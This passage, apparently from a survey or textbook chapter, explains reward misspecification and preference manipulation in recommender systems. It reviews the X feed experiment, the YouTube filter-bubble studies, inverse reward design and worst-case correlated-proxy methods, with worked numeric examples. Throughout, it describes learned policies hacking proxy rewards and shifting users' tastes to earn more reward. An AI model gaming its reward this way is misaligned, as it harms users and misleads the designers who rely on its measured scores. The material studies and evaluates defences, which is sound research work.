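These figures come from policies trained directly on the simulated users, whose preferences the researchers knew. For policies trained on the learned model instead, the penalty still raised the true total from 3.36 to 15.52. The model ranked the two policies correctly, but it estimated the unpenalised policy's total at 7.17, more than twice the true figure. An engineer who approved any policy with an estimated total above a fixed threshold could therefore approve a harmful one.

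Nobody can directly check the preferences estimated for real users, but engineers can check the predicted choices. In the simulation, poor predictions of choices were a useful warning that the assumed choice model was wrong. The method also needs logs from varied policies, since a model trained only on logs from football feeds has little basis for predicting how a gossip feed would affect people.

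### Choosing the baseline

The penalty depends on which preference paths the designer trusts. Using initial preferences as the baseline would penalise a feed that helped someone discover opera. Using random recommendations as the baseline allows some change, but random recommendations influence people too. In the simulation, a random feed moved users' tastes in the opposite direction from the unpenalised policies. If half of a real catalogue were gossip, a random feed would show everyone a lot of it, and the method would count the resulting taste for gossip as natural.

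Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that the difficulty is more general. They extend the Markov decision process so that the user's reward function can change, including through the system's actions. In one of their examples, a system can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. By his original preferences, the first step is worth −100. Once he has changed, he values each further step at +100, so the total over three steps is positive. Before the change, Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy content, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist. Afterwards, he wants the system always to show it, so no policy is best by both sets of preferences.

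Most people would side with the original Bob, but the numbers alone can't justify that, because they would be the same if Bob had hated his first piano lesson and then come to love playing. The researchers conclude that mathematics sometimes can't determine the right standard, so the designer has to make a value judgement.

They compare eight possible standards and find a weakness in each.

| Preferences that judge each step | Main weakness |
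|---|---|
| Those the user has at that moment | Can reward making her easier to please |
| Those she has at the end | Ignores any earlier objections |
| Her initial ones | Can lock in old tastes, or leave her later self unhappy |
| Those she would have had without the system | Gives up on improving her preferences, and can still allow harmful influence |
| Her current ones, with any influence forbidden | Often permits little beyond doing nothing |
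| Her current ones, for the next step only | Allows clickbait and gives up useful planning |
| One set that the designer considers correct | Needs a justification, and can still move her away from that set |
| Every set she could come to have | Often permits only doing nothing |

Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement implicitly use the first standard, because each click reflects the user's preferences at the time. The two trusted paths in the 2022 method correspond to the third and fourth standards.

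Serving a user's initial preferences can still lead a system to influence that user. In another of the researchers' examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he becomes.

The last standard in the table, unambiguous desirability, is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A policy meets it if the user would rate the policy at least as highly as doing nothing under every set of preferences they could come to have. For example, a lesson passes if the user would be glad of it both before and after taking it. In Bob's case, doing nothing is the only policy that passes.

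A feed has no obvious way of doing nothing, though. It could show a blank page, random posts or the latest posts from accounts the user follows, and each would affect her differently. Even the chronological option, which looks the most neutral, reflects earlier ranking, as it did in the audits.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues ran an experiment on X to measure how much the algorithmic feed changes whom people follow and what they think. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. The researchers recruited active American users, recorded which feed each already had, and randomly assigned everyone to one of the two for about seven weeks. A total of 4,965 people completed the final survey.

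This gives two separate comparisons. Among about 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed, some switched to the algorithm and the rest did not. Among about 3,760 who had been using the algorithm, some switched it off. The table gives the effect of each switch in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
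| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All views on policy and current news combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Following conservative accounts | +0.17 | +0.01 |
| Following conservative political activists | +0.18 | −0.01 |

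All the effects of turning the algorithm on are statistically significant except the one on partisanship and polarisation, and none of the effects of turning it off are significant. The 0.12 standard deviation shift in opinion is modest, as it would move someone from the middle of a bell curve to about the 55th percentile. The shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

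The accounts people followed may explain why the two switches had such different effects. The algorithm showed more posts by conservative activists, and people who had switched to it began to follow more of these activists. In the smaller group whose feeds the researchers could record, this also changed the chronological feed, where posts by conservative accounts were 60 per cent more common for people who had switched to the algorithm than for those who had not. Long-standing users of the algorithm who turned it off still followed the same accounts, so they continued to see much of the same content. The experiments during the 2020 election only turned ranking off, so they could have missed an effect that had already occurred.

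The asymmetry may also partly reflect existing differences between the groups. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated on average. Adjusting for the measured differences did not remove the asymmetry, but unmeasured ones, such as how much control people wanted over what they saw, could still contribute to it.

The experiment also provides only indirect evidence that the effects persist. The researchers never switched anyone to the algorithm and then back. They inferred persistence from the lack of change among people who had used the algorithm before the study began. Nature Asia's press release, *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), suggests more direct evidence by describing the effects as lasting after users return to a chronological feed.

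### Short exposure to one-sided recommendations

A shorter exposure had much less effect in four experiments on political videos, which Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) report in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. The experiments had nearly 9,000 participants, who used a website that imitated YouTube. A "filter bubble" is a feed that mostly shows people content they already agree with.

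An earlier version, Liu, Baum and colleagues' *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (2023), describes the design of the first three experiments, which had 7,851 participants. Each person started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four recommendations, watching up to five in all. The researchers took the videos and recommendations from YouTube and edited them to make two systems. One mostly recommended videos on the same side as the last one watched, and the other offered an equal mix of both sides.

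In Liu and colleagues' YouTube experiments, the choice of recommendation system changed which videos participants watched and how long they stayed, but had little effect on their opinions about the issue the videos covered or their hostility to political opponents. Participants watched for 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. Liu and colleagues caution that their design doesn't cover long-term exposure or people who are unusually easy to influence, so it can't rule out that YouTube radicalises some users.

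The two sets of results are compatible. Neither shows much effect on polarisation, and the shift in X users' policy views came after seven weeks of use, during which they could follow new accounts and keep seeing their posts. The content also differed, as the one-sided video system mostly gave people more of whichever side they had just watched, while X's algorithm raised the conservative share of the political posts that both Democrats and other users saw.

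Neither study shows that a deployed policy had learned to shift users' preferences to earn more reward. The recommendations on the imitation of YouTube followed fixed rules set by the researchers, so no policy was learning from the participants. The researchers who studied X compared two feeds and did not examine how the algorithm had been trained. If posts by conservative activists drew more responses, a weighted sum like the one Twitter had published a few months earlier would promote them and could change opinions as a side effect.

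To apply Kasirzadeh and Evans's test, researchers would need to know what the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users. A company could approximate this by training two policies on the same data, one with γ = 0 and one with γ close to 1, and randomly assigning users to them. After some months, it could show both groups the same feed and compare their choices. If the policy with γ close to 1 had moved users further towards tastes that are easier to satisfy, that would be evidence that optimising long-term reward had encouraged the shift.

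## Treating the reward itself as uncertain evidence of the goal

Penalising uncertain predictions protects a system from errors caused by small samples, but it has almost no effect on an item that many people have seen. Suppose an app has shown a video with a misleading title a million times, and users clicked on it 32 per cent of the time. The standard error of that click rate is about 0.05 percentage points, so a lower confidence bound with *k* = 1.64 subtracts less than 0.1 points and the video stays at the top of the ranking. In the notation of the first section, *r̂* − *r̄* is close to zero, but the proxy error, *r̄* − *v*, has not shrunk.

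Ranking cautiously, by the lower bound of the click rate, can even help a misleading video. An honest new video with a click rate of 35 per cent after 100 showings has a standard error of 4.8 points and a lower bound of about 27 per cent, so it ranks below the misleading one.

### Models that make the same mistake

Models trained on the same clicks will make similar predictions about the misleading video, so an ensemble won't reveal the problem either. The same happens when models are trained to predict user value from data with a common flaw. Suppose five models all overrate an item by 0.10 for the same reason, and each also has its own error with a standard deviation of 0.02. Averaging the five reduces the standard deviation of the individual errors to about 0.009 but leaves the shared error of 0.10 unchanged. The models differ by only about 0.02, so an engineer who used their disagreement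 to estimate the error would underestimate it fivefold.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied this problem with reward models that score a language model's answers. Training a language model to score well on one reward model did not improve its score on another reward model trained on the same data. Ensembles of reward models reduced the problem. They worked better when their members had different random settings from the start of pretraining than when they differed only in the final stage of training. But some failures remained because every model in the ensemble made similar errors.

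Ensembles are more useful where the models have no data. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes a small grid world in which single reward models gave spuriously high rewards to situations outside their training data. Some new agents trained on such a model did much better than the agent that had learned alongside it, but almost as many earned close to nothing. An ensemble of five models eliminated these failures. The ensemble could correct for this estimation uncertainty because nothing in the data had led all five models to make the same mistake.

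Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, included an ensemble in a later test. The proxy reward came from a small language model and the "true" reward from a model more than a hundred times larger. Training with the ensemble raised the proxy by 0.12 and the true reward by 0.15. A method that keeps the trained policy close to a reference policy raised the proxy by only 0.06 but the true reward by 0.54. The larger model's scores are also a proxy, so the test shows only which method did better on those scores.

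Retraining the reward model as the policy changes is not a reliable remedy either. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues describe how a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other and develop the same blind spots. An app that retrains its click model every night has a similar problem, because each night's data contain more clicks but no information about their value to users.

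### Inferring the goal from the reward someone wrote

To represent proxy error, a system needs several candidate goals instead of several predictions of the same signal. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) takes this approach, modelling the true reward as a random variable that the agent doesn't know and the proxy as an approximation of it.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents a way to infer the goal from the proxy. In its example, an engineer, Alice, writes a reward for a robot that will cross dirt and grass. She wants it to reach its target quickly and keep off the grass. She never thinks about lava, so her reward gives lava an arbitrary score, and a robot that maximises this reward may drive into it. The paper proposes that the robot should treat the reward as a choice Alice made with certain maps in mind. Those maps had no lava,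 so a reward that also penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour on them, and the robot can't rule out that she wants it to avoid lava.

Rewards in this method are weighted sums of features, much like the weighted sums of engagement signals in a feed. Let *w̃* be the weights the designer wrote, *w* the weights she may really want, and *φ̃* the average features of the behaviour that *w̃* produces in the environment she had in mind. The method assumes that she is more likely to write *w̃* if this behaviour is good by her real goal:

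$$P(\tilde w\mid w)\propto\exp\left(\beta\,w^{\top}\tilde\phi\right)$$

The number *β* measures her skill at designing rewards. If it is zero, she is equally likely to write any reward, and the one she wrote is no evidence of her goal. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate goal:

$$P(w\mid\tilde w)\propto P(w)\,\frac{\exp\left(\beta\,w^{\top}\tilde\phi\right)}{Z(w)}$$

Here *P*(*w*) is the prior probability of the goal, and *Z*(*w*) adds up the same exponential for every reward she could have written.

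This example applies the method to a feed, using invented numbers. A designer can rank items by clicks or by satisfaction, the share of showings that leave a user satisfied. Her real goal weights clicks at 0.9 and satisfaction at 0.1, or the reverse, and both goals are equally likely beforehand. She chooses to rank by clicks, and *β* is 10.

Suppose first that her catalogue contained only tutorials, which score 0.30 on both measures, and slide shows, which score 0.10 on both. Ranking by either measure would put tutorials first. She was therefore equally likely to write "clicks" under either goal, and the probability of each goal stays at 50 per cent.

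Now suppose the catalogue also contained pranks, with a click rate of 0.40 and no satisfied users. Ranking by clicks puts pranks first, and ranking by satisfaction puts tutorials first. Under the goal that favours clicks, pranks are worth 0.36 and tutorials 0.30, so the probability that she would choose clicks is 65 per cent. Under the goal that favours satisfaction, pranks are worth 0.04 and tutorials 0.30, so the probability that she would choose clicks is 7 per cent. Since she did choose clicks, the probability that her goal favours clicks rises to 65/(65 + 7), or about 90 per cent.

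The same reward is therefore strong evidence if she knew about the pranks, but no evidence if she didn't, or if the app recorded only clicks, because then she had nothing else to choose. Facebook's 2018 points are a plausible real example. They were some evidence of what the company wanted from the posts then in its feed, but weaker evidence of what it wanted from the angrier posts that publishers wrote in response.

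Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on small simulated maps. Their robot draws a set of plausible goals from the inferred distribution, scores each route under the goal it serves worst, and picks the route with the highest score. In one example, a robot that takes the reward literally drives through lava, and the cautious robot goes around it. In another, two sensors that always agreed during training give different readings for some squares, one indicating grass and the other the target. The literal robot heads for these squares, while the cautious one goes to a target on which both sensors agree. Clicks could similarly stop tracking satisfaction when clickbait enters a catalogue.

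The calculation takes a lot of computing power because *Z*(*w*) depends on how the system would behave under every reward the designer might have written. In a recommender, each alternative could require training another policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use approximations, such as sampling a limited number of alternatives.

### When doubt about the goal changes the choice

After the first catalogue in the example, the two goals are still equally likely. The system must now choose between two new items, C and D, whose click and satisfaction rates it knows exactly.

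| | Item C | Item D |
|---|---|---|
| Click rate | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Satisfaction | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Value if clicks have weight 0.9 | 0.293 | 0.195 |
| Value if clicks have weight 0.1 | 0.077 | 0.155 |
| Average value | 0.185 | 0.175 |
| Worst-case value | 0.077 | 0.155 |

A system that maximises the average of the two possible goals picks C. It would also pick C if it were certain that clicks and satisfaction each had a weight of 0.5, because that goal is the same as the average. Uncertainty about the goal therefore changes the choice only if the system is cautious, if it can gather information, or if thinking through the possible goals changes the average.

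The average changes if the evidence makes one goal more likely. C and D tie when the goal that favours clicks has a probability of 44 per cent, and below that D has the higher average. A designer who had been ranking by clicks alone might switch to D simply because she had listed other goals and given them enough weight. Carroll and colleagues' method for penalising preference shifts also uses this kind of average, since it adds up an item's value under several sets of preferences.

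A cautious system picks D because D has the better worst case. By doing so, it gives up 0.010 per recommendation on average if the probabilities are right, and 0.098 if the goal does favour clicks.

Another common cautious rule, however, is to minimise the largest regret, where regret is how far an item falls short of the best item under a given goal. A system that follows this rule picks C, because C's largest regret is 0.078 and D's is 0.098.

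The worst case also depends on where each goal's scale has its zero. Subtracting 0.25 from both items' values under the goal that favours clicks doesn't change which item ranks higher under that goal. But the worst-case value becomes 0.043 for C and −0.055 for D, so the cautious choice switches to C. To compare worst cases sensibly, a designer needs a common baseline, such as a value of zero for the current feed under every goal.

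A strict worst-case rule also ignores probabilities. If someone adds a third goal under which D is terrible, the system will reject D even if that goal has a one-in-a-million probability. Sampling a limited number of goals from the distribution, as the robot does, makes this less likely, but the sample size then partly determines how cautious the system is.

### What it is worth to ask

Suppose the system could learn the goal by asking the user. It would show C if she mainly cared about clicks and D if she mainly cared about satisfaction, for an average value of (0.293 + 0.155)/2 = 0.224. Without asking, the best average is 0.185, so a truthful answer raises the average by 0.039 per recommendation. If the interruption reduces value by 2 units, the gain from asking makes up for the loss after about 51 similar recommendations.

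All of this gain comes from the case where the answer changes what the system does. Half the time, the user favours clicks and the system shows C, as it would have anyway. The other half, it switches from C to D and gains 0.078.

The gain from asking falls from 0.039 to 0.021 if users report their goal correctly only 80 per cent of the time. It falls to zero if they are right only 55 per cent of the time, because C then has the higher average whatever they say. A cautious system, which would otherwise show D, gains more from a fully reliable answer (0.049), because asking also lets it avoid the lower average that comes with showing D.

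To learn which goal is right, a platform has to ask about the goal itself. Showing C another million times would measure its click rate even more precisely but wouldn't change either goal's probability. Satisfaction surveys measure how many people an item satisfies, but not how much satisfaction should count relative to clicks. A platform could learn that by asking people to choose between a feed full of items like C and one full of items like D.

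### Preparing for the worst reward that fits the proxy

Listing goals by hand is impractical for a large system. Liu and colleagues instead consider every reward that has a given correlation, *r*, with the proxy. As in *Correlated Proxies*, they measure the correlation under a reference policy, which could be the current feed. They scale the proxy and each candidate reward to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under that policy, so that all are measured from the same baseline. They then look for the policy with the best worst-case performance across the candidates.

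For any policy, the worst case has an exact formula:

$$r\,\bar P-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\bar P^2}$$

Here *P̄* is the policy's average proxy reward, and *χ*² measures how far its mix of actions differs from the reference policy's. Liu and colleagues prove that if the true reward is one of the candidates, the policy improves on the reference by at least this amount. The proof requires that the policy take only actions the reference policy sometimes takes. A feed that showed a new item would lose the guarantee, because the correlation does not limit how bad that item could be.

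Suppose the current feed shows tutorials, pranks, slide shows and adverts equally often. The scaled proxy is 1 for tutorials and pranks and −1 for the others, and *r* is 0.6.

- A feed of half tutorials and half pranks has *P̄* = 1 and *χ*² = 1, so its worst case is 0.6.
- A feed of pranks alone has *P̄* = 1 and *χ*² = 3, so its worst case is 0.6 − 0.8 × 1.41 = −0.53.

The proxy gives the same score to a feed that concentrates on pranks and one that also shows tutorials. Under this correlation, if pranks are worse than the average item, tutorials are good enough to make up for it, so overrating pranks would harm only the feed that concentrates on them. Caution about the reward therefore favours variety here, whereas penalising items with little data tends to concentrate a feed on popular ones.

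Liu and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to a pandemic, managing blood glucose, watering tomatoes in a grid world, and training a language model. They did not test it on recommendation, which they mention only as an example of reward hacking. The table compares their method with ORPO, the *Correlated Proxies* method, which maximises the proxy minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy. The reference policy scores zero on every task.

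| Task | True reward, ORPO | True reward, worst-case method | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, worst-case method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.91 | 12.70 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.04 | 1.25 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Blood glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 6.28 | 4.56 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 8.30 | 5.38 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

The new method has a better worst case than ORPO on all five tasks, but a lower true reward on three of them. On those three, caution makes its gain over the reference policy 25 to 35 per cent smaller than ORPO's. On the pandemic task, the new method improves on the reference policy, while ORPO does worse than the reference, which is the kind of failure the new method is meant to prevent.

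All the worst cases are still negative, whereas keeping the reference policy would give a worst case of zero, since every candidate reward averages zero under it. The training therefore doesn't find the policy with the best worst case, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that any of the trained policies beats the reference.

The results also depend heavily on *r*, which designers rarely know. Liu and colleagues tried nine values, from 0.1 to 0.9, and chose the one with the best worst case. On the traffic task, the policies trained with *r* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.4 earned more true reward than the reference policy, and the other seven earned less. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose *r* without some true rewards, and suggest estimating it from a sample where one is available. A platform could estimate *r* by comparing its proxy with survey answers about items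 in the current feed. But random variation in those answers would lower the measured correlation and make the policy more cautious than it should be.

### Discounting rewards when people disagree

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, uses disagreement as a warning that a reward may be wrong. The method divides the estimated value of each action by a number that grows with two kinds of uncertainty:

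$$J(s,a)=\frac{\mu(s,a)}{1+\lambda\left(\alpha\,\sigma_m(s,a)+\beta\,\sigma_h(s,a)\right)}$$

Here *μ* is the average estimate from several value functions, *σ<sub>m</sub>* is the standard deviation between them, and *σ<sub>h</sub>* is the standard deviation between human ratings of the action. With Singha's settings of *λ* = 2 and *α* = *β* = 0.5, an action with *μ* = 4, *σ<sub>m</sub>* = 0.2 and *σ<sub>h</sub>* = 0.8 scores 4/2 = 2. The formula resembles the weight that Gao and colleagues apply to uncertain values, but it also counts disagreement between human ratings as uncertainty.

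Singha assumes that the expected error in the reward is at most some increasing function of the two uncertainties, so the reward is most accurate where the models agree and the raters agree. The misleading video with a million showings could easily violate this assumption. The value functions would agree about it, and so would the raters if the title fooled them.

Discounting for disagreement between users can also penalise the wrong item more. Suppose users' answers about satisfaction are coded as 1 or 0, and their standard deviation, *σ<sub>h</sub>*, is 0.22 for item C, which almost nobody finds satisfying, and 0.36 for item D. If the models agree, discounting reduces C's click score from 0.32 to 0.26 and D's from 0.20 to 0.15. D loses a larger share of its score because opinions about it are more divided.

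The main test is a grid world where an agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching a goal and 4 for each visit to a trap, even though the true objective penalises trap visits. On the largest grid, which has three traps, the discounted agent visited traps 274 times in the last 100 episodes, 93.6 per cent fewer than the 4,289.5 visits by an ordinary learning agent. Three general methods for cautious or constrained learning did no better than the ordinary agent.

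The set-up favours the method, though. Singha simulated the human ratings with three artificial raters and gave one of them noise with a standard deviation of 1.0 at the traps and 0.2 elsewhere, so disagreement between the raters shows the agent where the traps are. On a real platform, no one could arrange for raters to disagree most about the items that harm users.

The agent may also have avoided the traps without learning the task. Its average reward on the largest grid was 1.23, but going straight to the goal would earn about 8. On the smallest grid, its true return was −4.0, which is what an agent would get by wandering for all 40 steps, losing 0.1 per step, and never reaching the goal.

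Some of the figures conflict. Singha gives the gap between observed and true return on the smallest grid as 3.2, but the returns, 9.1 and −4.0, differ by 13.1. Singha also reports 274 and 4,289.5 trap visits for the largest grid, but another table lists 10 and 141 over the same number of final episodes.

One comparison does support the point that uncertainty is useful only if it affects the decision. On the smallest grid, the ordinary agent hit the trap 16.2 times, and a version that measured both uncertainties but did not use them when choosing actions hit it 13.5 times. Discounting by the models' disagreement alone reduced the count to 4, and discounting by the raters' disagreement alone reduced it to 9. Using both discounts reduced it to about zero.

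Singha also ran tests on simulated walking and hopping robots, but none on recommendation, which appears only as an example. Training took two to three times as much computation as with a single value function.

### When the true goal is not among the candidates

A designer who considers only clicks and satisfaction will be confident about any item that does well on both. Suppose a drama series has a click rate of 0.30 and satisfies everyone who clicks. It is worth 0.30 under both goals, so it beats C and D on average and in the worst case, and asking which goal is right can't change the choice. If the series keeps people awake until three in the morning and the true goal includes sleep, the system has made a mistake that it couldn't detect using its candidate goals. Agreement between those goals is then as uninformative as agreement between models trained on the same clicks.

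Each formal method assumes that this problem does not arise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues infer the goal from a specified set of possible rewards. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which builds on their method, likewise assumes that the true reward belongs to the set. Its only other requirement is that the designer has a prior over the set and can approximately update it. A goal outside the set has a prior probability of zero, which Bayes' rule cannot raise, however much evidence arrives. Liu and colleagues' guarantee similarly holds only if the true reward has the assumed correlation with the proxy.

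One experiment by Liu and colleagues indicates how much an omission can matter. In a second version of their method, every candidate reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration in the traffic task. This narrower set of candidates makes the method less cautious, and its true reward on that task was 16.46, close to ORPO's 16.91. Its worst case over the proxy's features was 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic, both better than the reference policy. However, the true reward replaces speed with commuting time in the traffic task and adds political cost in the pandemic task. When the worst cases were recalculated with the true reward's features, they fell to −0.12 and −0.17, below the reference policy.

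Adding features makes it less likely that the set omits the true goal, and the designer doesn't always have to name each danger in advance. In the harder versions of the lava test, the designer never built a lava detector. The robot used raw sensor readings instead, and still avoided lava because the readings were unlike anything on the training maps. A feed could treat an unusual pattern of behaviour, such as watching at three in the morning, as a reason for doubt even if nobody had listed sleep as a goal. That would work only if the app records the pattern and it was rare when the designer chose the reward, since a pattern that was already common would not count as unusual.

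A larger set also makes caution more restrictive. With enough candidate goals, almost every item is bad under at least one, and a system that avoids all such items will barely depart from the current feed. Designers could shorten the list by asking people what they care about, but people who can choose only between clicks and satisfaction can't say that they want more sleep. Designers would have to let people answer in their own words, and then decide which answers to turn into something the system can measure.
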